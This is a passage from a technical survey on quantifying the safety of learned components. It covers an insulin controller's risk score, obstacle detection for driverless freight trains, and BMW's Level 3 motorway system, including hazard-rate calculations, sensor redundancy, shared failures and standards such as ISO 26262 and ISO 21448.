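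The team checked the scores by recalculating them with the same risk formula, using the actual glucose response instead of the predicted one. The original and recalculated scores fell on the same side of 0.25 in 98.12% of steps.

This is good evidence that the predictor can forecast the next glucose response, but it cannot show that the formula measures danger correctly, because the same formula produces both scores. Suppose the formula underestimates the risk of a dose whose main effect comes two hours later. The predicted and recalculated scores could both be 0.1, and the patient's blood sugar could still fall dangerously low. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested agreement with the controller's own risk target and had no independent clinical label.

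The disagreements were also mostly in one direction. The predicted score exceeded the threshold in 47.60% of steps and the recalculated score in 49.27%. Since the two disagreed in 1.88% of steps, the prediction was too low in about 1.8% of steps and too high in about 0.1%. At 480 steps a day, the predictor misses a high score eight or nine times daily.

Time spent with glucose below 70 mg/dL is a much closer measure of clinical harm. With the risk-gated controller, it was 4.2% for adults, about an hour a day, compared with 1.9% for each of two other learned controllers designed for safety. For adolescents it was 11.2%. The risk-gated controller kept glucose in the target range for longer than any of the others, 82.0% of the time for adults. With ten virtual patients, the variation between patients was larger than most of these differences. Handwritten rules also withheld insulin when glucose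 was clearly low or falling, so the results do not isolate the effect of the learned score.

A conformal interval around the predicted glucose would not be enough, because its coverage guarantee assumes exchangeable data. *Clinical Pathways as Safety Specifications for Physical AI in Hospital Wards* (2026) points out that physiological signals routinely violate this assumption around clinical events, when a patient most needs the interval to be right.

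### From a score to a rate of harm

A hazard analysis needs the probability that the whole system behaves dangerously in a given situation, and the three figures differ in how close they come to measuring it.

| Figure | What it covers | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Value at risk for the car | The smallest margin in a whole simulated run | The probability of breaking the rule, and evidence that the simulation matches the real hallway |
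| 90% interval for the drone | The error of the motion model at one moment | How often a miss brings the drone too close during a flight |
| 98.12% agreement for insulin | The controller's score for a dose | How often a dose with a low score is followed by dangerously low glucose |

The car's figure is the easiest to convert because each run includes the sensor, the network and the resulting movement, which lets testers count violations in the same data. For the drone, the 0.38% to 1.43% of flight time is more useful than the 90% figure, although an analyst would also want the number of separate incursions.

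Engineers often use such scores as alarms that hand control to a person or a backup system. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) states that conformal coverage of a score is "not an automatic bound on unsafe behavior". Engineers also have to show that the score tracks the hazard. The coverage guarantee can weaken when measurements depend on each other over time or when conditions change.

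A guarantee can still hold after a dangerous change. Suppose a monitor scores how unusual each camera image looks, with a threshold that limits alarms to 5% of images, and the car's tyres then wear down. The images look the same, so the alarm rate stays at 5%, but the car takes longer to stop. Other changes affect the scores themselves. *When Environments Shift* (2026) lists changes in traffic density, visibility and social norms that may invalidate a safety guarantee from the training conditions.

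An alarm must also trigger a safe response. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) uses a conformal threshold to decide when a backup controller should take over, but does not certify that the backup is safe. *Staggered Integral Online Conformal Prediction for Safe Dynamics Adaptation* (2026) assumes that a safe command exists at every step, and notes that this is a property of the controller that the conformal predictor cannot provide. For example, a correct interval for braking error does not help a car that is already too close to an obstacle to stop in time.

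*Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026) ranked completed robot runs by internal warning scores. It did not test a supervisor, a fallback or a safety guarantee, and it limits its claims accordingly. For actual use, it recommends setting the alarm threshold on separate data and measuring false alarms, missed failures and usable warning time in independent runs.

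## Obstacle detection for driverless trains

Unlike the drone and insulin work, two studies from the University of Bremen calculate a rate of dangerous failures, in this case for freight trains that run with no staff on board. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) use the probability that an image classifier misses an obstacle to calculate how often per hour the whole detection system would miss one. In *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023) revise that calculation and add a method for testing the classifier.

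In this design, a neural network only classifies camera images, and conventional software called the kernel controls the train. If an obstacle is far away, the kernel slows the train with the ordinary brakes to give the obstacle time to move, and stops the train if the obstacle stays. If the obstacle is too close for that, the kernel applies the emergency brakes. Programmers write these rules by hand, so engineers can verify them with established methods. The signalling system keeps other trains off the track, so the detector only has to find people, fallen trees or cars on a level crossing. The dangerous error is to report a clear track when something is on it.

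### The limit for missed obstacles

A tolerable hazard rate is the highest acceptable rate of a particular dangerous failure, in this case missing an obstacle. Railway engineers group these rates into safety integrity levels (SILs), from SIL 1 to SIL 4, the strictest. The level also determines how rigorously they must develop the function, as the ASIL does for cars. The Bremen studies use the SIL 3 limit of $10^{-7}$ per hour, or one missed obstacle in ten million hours.

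Gleirscher and colleagues justify SIL 3 by arguing that a freight train collision endangers fewer people than a passenger train collision. They also cite a German research project, ATO-RISK, according to which obstacle detection needs at most SIL 3. The railway standards of the time set no limit for driverless trains on open lines, so $10^{-7}$ is an anticipated requirement. Peleska and colleagues exclude trains carrying dangerous goods, which would still have a driver on board.

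### Two channels and a voter

Each detection module has two channels, each with its own camera, processor and power supply. One channel uses conventional image processing and the other uses a neural network, although two differently trained networks are also possible. A component called the voter combines their results. If either channel reports an obstacle, so does the module. If the two distance estimates differ, the voter passes on the shorter one. If the channels disagree for long, it reports a fault.

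To find out how a module could miss an obstacle, the team drew a fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from a dangerous event to the combinations of faults that could cause it. One branch covers cases in which the channels disagree and a fault in the voter hides the disagreement. Another covers simultaneous failures, in which both cameras deliver bad images or both classifiers miss the obstacle. The calculation excludes software bugs because the team assumes that development to SIL 4 has removed them. The tree includes failure of the neural network as a basic event with a probability, just as it would include a hardware fault such as a broken wire.

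The team then translated the module into a continuous-time Markov chain, a model of states and the rates of moving between them. Each state represents how far the two channels have got with an image and what they have passed on. A program called a model checker explores all the states to calculate the probability that the module misses an obstacle. In parametric model checking, the error probabilities of the two channels remain symbols, so the result is a formula into which engineers can insert better values later.

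In the formula, sensor and voter faults hardly affect the probability that a module misses an obstacle, which is approximately the product of the two channels' error probabilities.

### From a 4% error to a hazard rate

Suppose each channel misses 4% of obstacles. If the channels fail independently, both miss the same obstacle with probability

$$0.04 \times 0.04 = 0.0016.$$

The studies assume that a train meets an obstacle, or conditions that degrade the images, twice a day. A single module therefore fails at a rate of

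$$\frac{2}{24} \times 0.0016 \approx 1.3 \times 10^{-4} \text{ per hour},$$

more than 1,000 times the limit. Gleirscher and colleagues print $6 \times 10^{-5}$ for this product, which the later report corrects.

The proposed system has three modules, and the train brakes unless all three report a clear track. If the modules also fail independently, the rate is

$$\frac{2}{24} \times 0.0016^3 \approx 3.4 \times 10^{-10} \text{ per hour},$$

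about 300 times lower than the limit. With only two modules, the rate would be $2.1 \times 10^{-7}$, roughly twice the limit.

The 4% comes from published results on image classification, not from tests of this detector. Gleirscher and colleagues concluded from the literature that neither kind of channel could get below 2% at the time. Peleska and colleagues add that railway industry experts found their estimates plausible, including an error probability of 5% for the network.

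Even if every channel missed 10% of obstacles, the hazard rate would be $8.3 \times 10^{-8}$, which still meets the limit. The rate is low mainly because the calculation multiplies six error probabilities, which is valid only if the channels fail independently.

The calculation also treats each encounter as a single decision. In one of the report's examples, the network processes ten images a second, so an obstacle in view for ten seconds appears in 100 images. If misses were independent between images, the network would almost certainly detect the obstacle in at least one and the train would brake, so the calculated rate would be far too high. But if the network cannot recognise a dark tree trunk, it may miss the trunk in all 100.

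The formula for three modules leaves out the final voter. A SIL 4 component may fail dangerously up to $10^{-8}$ times per hour, about 30 times the calculated rate of $3.4 \times 10^{-10}$ for the whole system. Adding this would still keep the total below $10^{-7}$, but the calculated rate is too low as an estimate of the actual rate.

The design improves safety but increases false alarms. If each channel independently reported an obstacle in 2% of images of clear track, at least one of the six would raise an alarm in 11% of images. At ten images a second, that is about one alarm a second, so the train would hardly move unless the system ignored brief alarms. Peleska and colleagues suggest that agreement between two modules out of three could eventually be enough. With a 4% error rate per channel, this arrangement would give $6.4 \times 10^{-7}$ per hour, and each channel's error rate would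 have to fall to about 2.5% to meet the limit.

### Testing by equivalence classes

The direct way to measure a network's error probability is to show it $n$ independent images of obstacles and count the share $\hat p$ that it misses. Because chance could have made this share too low, testers add a margin to get an upper confidence limit:

$$\hat p + \frac{1}{2n} + z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}.$$

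Here $z$ depends on the desired confidence and is 3.09 for 99.9%. For an error probability of about 4%, Peleska and colleagues calculate that a margin of error of 0.001 requires 367,702 images. This margin is much smaller than the hazard calculation needs. If the channels really are independent, it is enough to show that each error probability is below 10%, which would take only about 120 images.

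Peleska and colleagues object to the direct test for another reason. The network may process images in the same way even if they look different to people, so testers cannot show that their sample has exercised all the relevant parts of the network. The researchers therefore divide the possible images into equivalence classes, which are groups of images that the network processes in the same way. Two images belong to the same class if a chain of straight lines connects them in the space of all images, and the network's answer stays the same along the whole chain and is either correct throughout or wrong throughout. Each line is a gradual blend from one image into another.

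The test then proceeds as follows:

1. Sort the images used for training and validation into classes.
2. Draw random batches of new images, each large enough to include at least one image from every known class.
3. If an image fits no known class, create a new one and enlarge the batches if necessary.
4. Calculate the share of missed obstacles in each batch, and use the variation between batches to set the upper confidence limit.

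With $w$ batches, an average share $\bar p$ and a standard deviation $\bar\sigma$ between batches, the limit is

$$\bar p + t\,\frac{\bar\sigma}{\sqrt{w}},$$

where $t$ comes from Student's t distribution. The method also provides for a separate estimate of the probability that an image belongs to an undiscovered class, and it counts all such images as missed obstacles.

The report illustrates the method with invented values: ten types of obstacle, at most two of them in an image, and three classes for each way of getting such an image wrong. This gives 165 classes of missed obstacles and 165 of false alarms, each containing about 0.012% of all images. Finding every class, an example of the coupon collector's problem, would take about 53,000 images on average, and about 86,000 for a 99% chance of finding them all. Ten batches of 86,000 would be more than twice as many images as the direct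 test needs.

With the larger sample, the estimate $\bar p$ is still the number of missed obstacles divided by the number of images. The classes add evidence that the test covered all the network's known behaviours.

The result also needs converting before it goes into the hazard calculation. In the example, the network misses an obstacle in 2% of all images. Half of the images contain obstacles, so it misses 4% of obstacles, which is the rate the Markov model requires.

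### Whether the classes are complete

Testers can discover a new class only if one of its images appears in the test. If 367,702 images contain no new class, the same reasoning as for failure-free runs rules out, with 99.9% confidence, any missing class that makes up more than about 0.002% of images. Many smaller classes could still be missing and together make up a larger share.

A more basic difficulty is that the network produces the same output for an empty track as for an obstacle it misses. Analysing the network cannot distinguish these cases, so someone has to label the images. The blends between images also need labels, and when a photograph of a clear track is gradually blended into one with a fallen tree, it is unclear at what point the image starts to show an obstacle.

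No public collection of images of obstacles on railway tracks existed, so Peleska and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They treated the digits 0, 1 and 2 as obstacles and all others as clear track. Their small network classified 98.99% of the validation images correctly. The algorithm sorted almost all of the 60,000 training images into just five classes and took about three and a half hours for the largest group.

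The network missed 6 of the 18,623 "obstacles" in the training images, or 0.03%. In the 10,000 test images it made 52 critical errors among roughly 3,100 obstacles, a miss rate of about 1.7%. This gap shows why testers need images that the network was not trained on. The report concludes that the network is suitable for the detection system of a driverless freight train, but an experiment with handwritten digits does not support that conclusion. The experiment does show that the class calculations are feasible for a small network.

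### Whether the test images represent the line

The confidence limits also assume that the test images are independent and occur in the same proportions as on the railway. Consecutive frames of a film are not independent, so 100 images of the same fallen tree provide little more evidence than one. At two encounters a day, a single train would need about 500 years to collect images from 367,702 separate encounters. A large fleet could do this faster, but in practice most of the images would have to be staged or artificial. Peleska and colleagues planned to investigate a proposal to enlarge railway data sets artificially.

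A network's error rate depends on the mix of obstacles it encounters, as with low sun in the braking example. If a network misses 2% of vehicles and 20% of fallen branches, its error rate is 2.9% when branches make up 5% of the test images, but 11% on a forest line where half the obstacles are branches.

### Whether the channels fail independently

Because the channels have separate cameras and power supplies, it is reasonable to argue that their hardware fails independently. Bad weather can affect all cameras at once, but the team expects the sensors to detect this. Dense fog produces images without recognisable shapes, and heavy snow or a sandstorm produces random noise. At least one channel should then report a fault, and the train stops. This fault detection seems less likely to work at dusk or in light mist, when the images still contain recognisable shapes but a person in dark clothing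 barely stands out.

To show that the classifiers themselves are independent, the Bremen team proposes to identify the pixels that determined each channel's answer, then use a statistical test, the chi-squared test, to check whether the pixels used by one channel are related to those used by the other. For example, one channel might recognise a car by its wheels and the other by its radiator grille. If the test finds a relationship, the engineers retrain the network or change its structure.

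This test does not show whether the channels' errors are related. Two good detectors should both use pixels from the part of the image where the car is, so the pixels they use will be related even if their errors are not. Channels that use different pixels can also fail on the same obstacles. For example, one channel may rely on a car's wheels and the other on its grille, but both are hard to recognise in the dark.

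Suppose each of the six channels misses 2% of ordinary obstacles and 20% of fallen branches, and their errors are independent for any given type of obstacle. If one obstacle in 20 is a branch, each channel has an average error of 2.9%, and the Bremen formula gives $5 \times 10^{-11}$ per hour. But the probability that all six channels miss a branch is $0.2^6 = 6.4 \times 10^{-5}$, so the true rate is $2.7 \times 10^{-7}$ per hour. This is more than 5,000 times the calculated rate and exceeds the limit. The table compares this case with others, all with two encounters a day.

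| Assumption | Probability that the system misses an obstacle | Missed obstacles per hour | Multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six independent channels, each missing 4% | 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.003 |
| Six independent channels, each missing 10% | 10⁻⁶ | 8.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.8 |
| 2% for most obstacles, 20% for one in 20 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.7 |
| 4%, with both channels of a module always failing together | 6.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 53 |
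| All six channels miss one obstacle in 10,000 | 10⁻⁴ | 8.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 83 |

To meet the limit, the six channels may jointly miss no more than about one obstacle in 830,000. Testers could check this by showing the same images to all the channels and counting the obstacles that every channel misses. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) describes a related measure for pairs of classifiers. It compares how often both are right or both are wrong on the same image with how often this would happen if their errors were independent. For the train, a direct test at 95% confidence would need about 2.5 million independent obstacle images with no joint misses. That is about seven times the report's figure for one network, but the test would check the assumption on which the result depends most.

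### Standards and conditions for approval

In Europe, EN 50128 covers the certification of railway software and EN 50129 that of electronic signalling systems. Peleska and colleagues would use these standards for the kernel and the other conventional parts of the train, but neither covers functions learned from data. EN 50129 also accepts redundancy only as a protection against random hardware faults, whereas a network that has not learned to recognise branches has a systematic weakness. The railway standards therefore provide no basis for the multiplication that brings the hazard rate below the limit.

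For the detector, the team uses ANSI/UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, and the later report adds ISO 21448. Both standards allow a safety case to include errors that remain because of imperfect training. ANSI/UL 4600 sets no numerical limit for these errors, so the $10^{-7}$ has to come from the railway side.

On this basis, Peleska and colleagues consider driverless freight and metro trains certifiable, but not high-speed passenger trains, because the published evidence on obstacle detection extends only to 120 km/h. They conclude from their risk calculation that three camera-based modules can be safe enough, but state in their chapter on the train's architecture that no single sensor technology is reliable enough to use alone. The recommendation to combine cameras with radar or lidar is safer to follow, because cameras can easily share a weakness.

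Other researchers have looked for ways to check a network's output while the train is running. Peleska and colleagues describe work by Gruteser and colleagues in which conventional image processing re-examines each object the network detects. *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* (2024) is about validating AI-based train systems and cites that group's formal model of a train with learned obstacle detection. Re-examining detected objects can expose a false alarm or a wrong label, but it can't reveal an obstacle that the network missed completely.

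## BMW's Level 3 motorway system

The train detector was only a proposal, but BMW sold a car whose safety argument also depends on several sensors rarely failing together. Personal Pilot L3 drove the 7 Series saloon in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h and let the driver look away from the road. Werling and colleagues describe the safety framework behind its development and regulatory approval. Their examples sacrifice some realism for clarity, particularly in the numbers, so the figures below illustrate the method, not the actual car's risk.

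The framework uses failure-rate posteriors for the neural networks and no weight posterior.

### A risk budget for each hazard

The engineers begin by defining the product. The example system follows traffic in its own lane by day or night, and asks the driver to take over in rain or before roadworks. Its acceptance criterion is a positive risk balance. In the invented accident statistics, human drivers cause 140 severe injuries and 10 deaths in a billion hours of comparable driving, so the limit for severe or fatal injuries is

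$$\frac{140+10}{10^9} = 1.5\times10^{-7} \text{ per hour}.$$

The engineers tighten this with a safety factor and count only crashes that the system itself causes. The combined risk from all hazards has to fit within the budget.

They then list hazard scenarios and estimate the injury rate for each one with a product much like the one in the ISO 21448 annex:

$$\lambda_{\text{injury}} = \lambda_s\, p_b\, p_c\, p_i.$$

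Here $\lambda_s$ is how often the scenario occurs per hour, $p_b$ is the probability that it leads to dangerous behaviour, $p_c$ is the probability that this behaviour leads to a collision, and $p_i$ is the probability that the collision causes an injury of the chosen severity.

A tree falling just in front of the car is so rare that the engineers can accept the risk even if the car never reacts. At $6\times10^{-9}$ events per hour and a one-in-ten chance of severe injury, it contributes $6\times10^{-10}$ severe-injury events per hour. Automatic lane changes would require a failure rate that seems unrealistically low for the planned sensors, so the engineers remove the function.

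The main example is a partially blocked lane. A vehicle has stopped between two lanes, and the car in front steers around it, leaving BMW's car heading straight for the obstacle. This happens once every 50 hours. Without a reaction a collision is certain, and one in ten is fatal. The engineers allow this scenario $10^{-9}$ deaths per hour, a tenth of the human rate in the invented statistics. The probability that the car fails to react must therefore not exceed

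$$p_b = \frac{10^{-9}}{0.02 \times 1 \times 0.1} = 5\times10^{-7},$$

or one failure in two million encounters.

### Estimating failure rates from few failures

For each sensor, the framework uses the same flat-prior estimate as for the detector with no misses in 1,000 encounters. If the true miss probability is $p$, the probability of $k$ misses in $n$ encounters is proportional to $p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$, so the posterior mean is

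$$\frac{\int_0^1 p^{k+1}(1-p)^{n-k}\,dp}{\int_0^1 p^{k}(1-p)^{n-k}\,dp} = \frac{k+1}{n+2}.$$

For a continuous task such as keeping in lane, engineers count failures per hour instead. If failures follow a Poisson process with rate $\lambda$, the probability of $k$ failures in $T$ hours is proportional to $\lambda^k e^{-\lambda T}$. A flat prior over all positive rates gives the posterior mean

$$\frac{\int_0^\infty \lambda^{k+1}e^{-\lambda T}\,d\lambda}{\int_0^\infty \lambda^{k}e^{-\lambda T}\,d\lambda} = \frac{k+1}{T}.$$

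With no lane-keeping failures in 2,000 hours, the estimated failure rate is $5\times10^{-4}$ per hour. This estimate is the mean of a gamma posterior whose rate parameter is the test duration $T$. Werling and colleagues print the parameter as 1, which would make the estimate $k+1$ after $k$ failures, however long the test lasted, but their final formula is correct.

Both estimates are posterior means, so the true failure rate can easily be higher. Two million encounters without a miss would lower the estimate to $5\times10^{-7}$. It would take six million to show with 95% confidence that the probability is no higher than that, as in the failure-free tests described earlier.

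### Two votes out of three

Two million encounters are too many to stage on a test track, so the example design has three separate channels (radar, camera and lidar), each with its own neural network for tracking objects. A simple rule in each channel checks whether an object is closer than the safe stopping distance. The car makes an emergency stop if at least two channels request one, so no single channel can prevent a stop by missing an object or cause one by a false detection.

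In 1,000 staged encounters, the three sensors miss the obstacle 0, 1 and 2 times. Their estimated miss probabilities are $p_1 = 1/1002$, $p_2 = 2/1002$ and $p_3 = 3/1002$, or roughly 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.3%. If the sensors fail independently, the probability that at least two miss the same obstacle is

$$p_1p_2 + p_1p_3 + p_2p_3 - 2p_1p_2p_3 \approx 1.1\times10^{-5}.$$

To reach the same estimate by testing the complete system as a black box, the team would need about 100,000 stops without a failure, 100 times as many as with this design.

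The result is still 22 times the allowed $5\times10^{-7}$. A later version of the example misprints the three estimates as $1\times10^{-4}$, $2\times10^{-4}$ and $3\times10^{-4}$, a tenth of what its own formula produces. With those values the voted figure would be $1.1\times10^{-7}$, and the design would appear to pass. With the correct formula and independent sensors, each sensor would have to get through about 2,450 encounters without a miss to meet the limit.

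### Misses that the sensors share

Suppose each sensor misses 0.2% of obstacles, and a tenth of these misses come from something that blinds all three sensors at once. The probability of a shared miss is then $0.1 \times 0.002 = 2\times10^{-4}$, about 18 times the voted figure, and voting cannot reduce it.

| Share of misses common to all three sensors | Probability of a shared miss | Multiple of the voted 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | Multiple of the allowed 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
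|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025% | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.05 | 1 |
| 1% | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.8 | 40 |
| 10% | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 18 | 400 |
| 25% | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 46 | 1,000 |

Shared misses would use up the whole allowance if they made up one in every 4,000 of a sensor's misses. The staged encounters produced three misses in total, far too few to rule out that rate. At a miss rate of 0.2%, collecting 4,000 misses from one sensor would take two million encounters.

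Werling and colleagues support the assumption of independence with technical measures. The sensors use different physical principles, the networks train on separate data sets, and the engineers check the shared training tools for errors. These are good reasons to expect fewer shared misses, but they do not show how many remain. Werling and colleagues also warn that radar and lidar can both struggle to separate a stationary object from the background, and the obstacle in their main example is stationary. Their remedy is to estimate each sensor's miss rate for stationary objects. This captures the higher miss rates, but does not show whether the sensors miss the same vehicles.

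There is some experimental evidence on shared errors. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, measured how often neural networks make mistakes on the same images. If two networks each have error probability $p$ and their errors have correlation $\rho$, both are wrong with probability

$$p_{\text{both}} \approx \rho p + p^2.$$

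A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship between the errors, and 1 means that the networks always fail together. On handwritten letters, the correlation was 0.71 for networks trained on the same data and 0.58 for networks trained on separate data. Using different network designs barely changed it. When five networks were given views of three-dimensional digits from different angles, a crude stand-in for different sensors, the average correlation fell to about 0.25. If two networks each had a miss rate of 0.2%, that correlation would give a joint miss rate of $5\times10^{-4}$, as in the last row of the table.

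These networks were small and wrong on roughly 10% to 30% of images, and Gottschalk and colleagues caution that the results do not apply directly to camera, lidar and radar, where the correlation could be much lower. But they calculate that proving a sufficiently low correlation takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly. For the blocked lane, their formula requires more than five million encounters, so redundancy does not reduce the amount of testing if the engineers have to prove independence statistically.

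Engineers can also look for shared causes one by one, but they have little research or data to start from. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, reviewed research on camera, lidar and radar faults and found no systematic catalogue of how different kinds of fault interact. Public data sets for difficult driving conditions mostly cover weather and include few examples of calibration errors, faulty firmware or several faults at once.

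### A network of influences

BMW's framework uses a Bayesian network to represent the shared causes that engineers have identified. For example, rain shortens the distance at which a sensor detects an obstacle and makes the road slippery, so late detections and long braking distances tend to occur together. A Bayesian network is a diagram with arrows from each variable to the ones that directly depend on it, together with a probability distribution for each variable given its causes. It is not a neural network.

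The diagram also lets the engineers combine data from different sources, so no single data set has to contain all the variables. Customers' cars provide data on traffic, test-track runs measure how the new sensors perform, and accident records give the probability of injury for a given impact.

The engineers run a factor screening to decide which conditions to include. One example tests how four conditions affect the detection distance: the obstacle's sideways position, its angle, the car's speed and rain. Changing one condition at a time takes 100 runs and shows no effect of the angle, while testing all 16 combinations six times takes 96 runs and shows that the angle matters.

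The invented data show why. They come from the formula

$$y = 3 + x_1 - 2x_2 + 3x_3 - 2x_2x_3 + \text{noise},$$

where $x_1$ is the position, $x_2$ the angle and $x_3$ the speed, each set to −1 for low or +1 for high. At low speed the two terms containing the angle cancel, while at high speed they add up to $-4x_2$. The first method changes the angle only at low speed, so it cannot find the effect however often the team repeats the runs. A hazard analysis that considers triggering conditions one at a time could miss a weakness of this kind in the same way.

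The engineers then fit a statistical model that predicts each sensor's detection distance from the conditions that affect it. In the example for one sensor, the model explains about 48% of the variation in the logarithm of the distance, and the engineers treat the rest as independent random noise. If part of that noise comes from an unrecorded condition that affects all the sensors, such as an unusual vehicle shape, the calculation again overstates the benefit of voting. The framework can include correlated noise, but the engineers need recordings that show the correlation.

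### Simulating the blocked lane

With the network complete, a computer generates a large number of artificial encounters. In each one, it

1. draws the obstacle's type and position and the speed of BMW's car from distributions fitted to traffic data;
2. draws a detection distance for each sensor under those conditions;
3. takes the middle of the three distances at which the channels request braking, because the second request triggers the stop;
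4. calculates the speed of any collision; and
5. uses that speed and the masses of the vehicles to find the probability of injury.

If the car travels at speed $v_0$ and starts to brake with deceleration $a$ at a distance $d$ from the obstacle, it hits the obstacle at

$$v_{\text{crash}} = \sqrt{v_0^2 - 2ad}.$$

The example uses a deceleration of 7 m/s², at which a car travelling at 60 km/h needs about 20 metres to stop. If it starts braking 15 metres from an obstacle, it hits the obstacle at about 30 km/h. A pass-or-fail test would count this as a complete failure, but the simulation gives credit for the lower speed.

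Over 100,000 simulated encounters, the average probability of a severe or fatal injury is $5.60\times10^{-5}$. At 0.02 encounters an hour, this is $1.12\times10^{-6}$ per hour. The risk from the blocked lane alone therefore exceeds the budget for all hazards by a factor of 7.5, which the paper rounds to an order of magnitude.

The paper reports a margin of $\pm1.08\times10^{-5}$ on the injury probability. Like the margins for the simulated steering network, this margin covers only chance variation between runs, not mistakes in the traffic data, the injury model or the assumption of independence.

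The simulated figure is also about five times the probability that two sensors miss the obstacle completely, so these double misses would account for only about a fifth of the risk even if every one caused a severe injury. Most of the rest comes from sensors detecting the obstacle too late, which the voting example does not include in its failure counts.

### Finding the source of the risk

A global sensitivity analysis measures how much each input affects the result across the whole range of simulated encounters. Here, the speed of BMW's car is the main cause of the risk. At higher speeds, the sensors detect the obstacle later and the car needs more room to stop. More precise brake control would hardly reduce the risk.

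The engineers decide against removing the sensor software's short delay before it reports an object, because this would cause more false braking. They also decide against lowering the system's top speed, because the system would then be available too rarely. In the traffic data, obstacles of this kind appear when the next lane is congested, so the engineers instead limit how much faster the car may drive than the traffic beside it. They choose the limit with a local sensitivity analysis, in which they make small changes to one setting and recalculate the risk. Werling and colleagues state that the new limit keeps the system within the overall budget, but they do not publish the recalculated risk.

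A simulation by the safety company Exida, which employs one of the BMW framework's four authors, led to a similar solution. Fraunhofer's *Explainable Statistical Evaluation of an Automated Driving System Functionality*, a preview of a 2024 conference talk, describes the simulation, in which a vehicle cuts in on a motorway. Exida started from German accident records, which give $1.41\times10^{-7}$ deaths per motorway hour at an assumed average speed of 100 km/h, and allotted the scenario $2\times10^{-8}$ per hour. Over the full range of traffic conditions, the simulated system missed this target by a wide margin. It met the target only with diverse redundant sensors and limits on the conditions in which it was active. Exida proposes that the car monitor the surrounding traffic and return responsibility to the driver when conditions leave the permitted range.

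Exida compared the restricted system with the target and obtained a p-value below $10^{-34}$, but the value is that small mostly because the simulation included so many encounters. Manufacturers had not released their fleet data for publication, so Exida based the distributions on experience. The study gives no comparable support for systems whose sensors share weaknesses, such as poor performance in low contrast.

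### Objections to the standards

Werling and colleagues consider the existing standards workable for driver assistance, where the driver is the backup. A lane-keeping system can have a simple limit on steering force, and the driver corrects the smaller errors. At Level 3 this backup is limited, so safety depends much more on the learned perception system.

They also object to how ISO 26262 treats redundancy. The standard lets engineers develop redundant channels to a lower integrity level only if each channel meets the original safety requirement by itself. A sensor that occasionally misses a vehicle cannot do this, so all three channels keep the original level even though the voter tolerates a failure in any one of them. This is expensive, but given the table of shared misses, less rigorous development would be hard to justify until someone can show that the channels rarely fail together.

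They also object to how the standard turns estimates into broad classes. In the blocked-lane example, the tolerated rate of dangerous behaviour is $0.02 \times 5\times10^{-7} = 10^{-8}$ per hour. In IEC 61508, a general industrial safety standard, this rate is on the border between the two strictest integrity levels. ISO 26262 rates the same hazard ASIL B, the second-lowest of its four levels. The two scales are not equivalent, but the comparison shows how little of the calculation the rating reflects.

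The ASIL table also implies a level of acceptable risk, which is the same for every hazard regardless of how many hazards there are. This level does not depend on how safely people drive in the same conditions, so it can be too strict for one system and too lenient for another. Werling and colleagues would replace it with a separately chosen risk criterion and a direct link between ASILs and failure probabilities.

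Under ISO 21448, manufacturers of Level 3 systems should break down a vehicle's risk limit into component targets, but the framework paper finds the standard vague about how to do so. The standard mentions stochastic simulation and sensitivity analysis without explaining them. Keeping its analysis separate from that of ISO 26262 also duplicates work and can leave gaps in responsibility. ISO/PAS 8800, the newer document on AI in road vehicles, assumes that someone has already derived the component targets.

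BMW's framework still partly separates performance limits from faults. Its simulation includes only performance limits, such as late detections. The engineers rely on ISO 26262 for software bugs, and the simulated figure includes no probability for them. Exida does allow for hardware failures by subtracting $10^{-8}$ per hour from its overall target.

### Monitoring and withdrawal from sale

After release, BMW checks whether the cars encounter conditions that the model did not predict. A team analyses every minimal-risk manoeuvre, in which the car stops itself if, for example, the driver does not take over in time. If incidents cluster on a stretch of road, the company can switch the system off there. Werling and colleagues report that the system was operating within expectations but publish no field data.

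Monitoring can reveal a serious mistake in the model fairly soon, but confirming the injury rate takes far longer. By the rule used in the braking example, demonstrating the limit of $1.5\times10^{-7}$ with 95% confidence would take 20 million hours without a severe injury. If each car used the system for 50 hours a year (an invented figure), this would require 400,000 cars for a year.

BMW no longer sells the system in new cars. It began taking orders in December 2023 and planned to fit the system from March 2024. In February 2026, electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* reported that BMW would drop it from the revised 7 Series because of its high cost and limited use. Mercedes-Benz had recently shelved its own Level 3 system. BMW's head of development, Joachim Post, later confirmed the decision. BMWBLOG quotes him as saying that "we no longer have a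 level 3 offer" because demand was too low to make it profitable.

None of these reports gives safety as the reason. The system did not work in rain, below 3°C or in construction zones, and BMWBLOG gives its German price as €5,110. The Level 2 replacement, which costs €1,450 in the smaller iX3, works at up to 130 km/h but requires the driver to watch the road. Narrow operating conditions reduce both the number of hazards engineers have to analyse and customers' chances to use the system.

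BMW Group's *The new BMW 7 Series* lists only Level 2 assistance for the revised car, on sale from July 2026. Padeanu (2026) reported in *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* that the company was still developing Level 3 technology in late November.

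## Can a learned component's weaknesses be treated as fixed?

BMW's engineers budgeted risk for hazard scenarios they had listed in advance. ISO 21448 also uses lists, which cover functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions. Such lists suit software whose behaviour follows from decisions that people made and wrote down. Conrad and Schildbach (2024), in *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF*, applied the standard's method to such software, a planner that chooses a car's path on German motorways.

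### A list for a conventional planner

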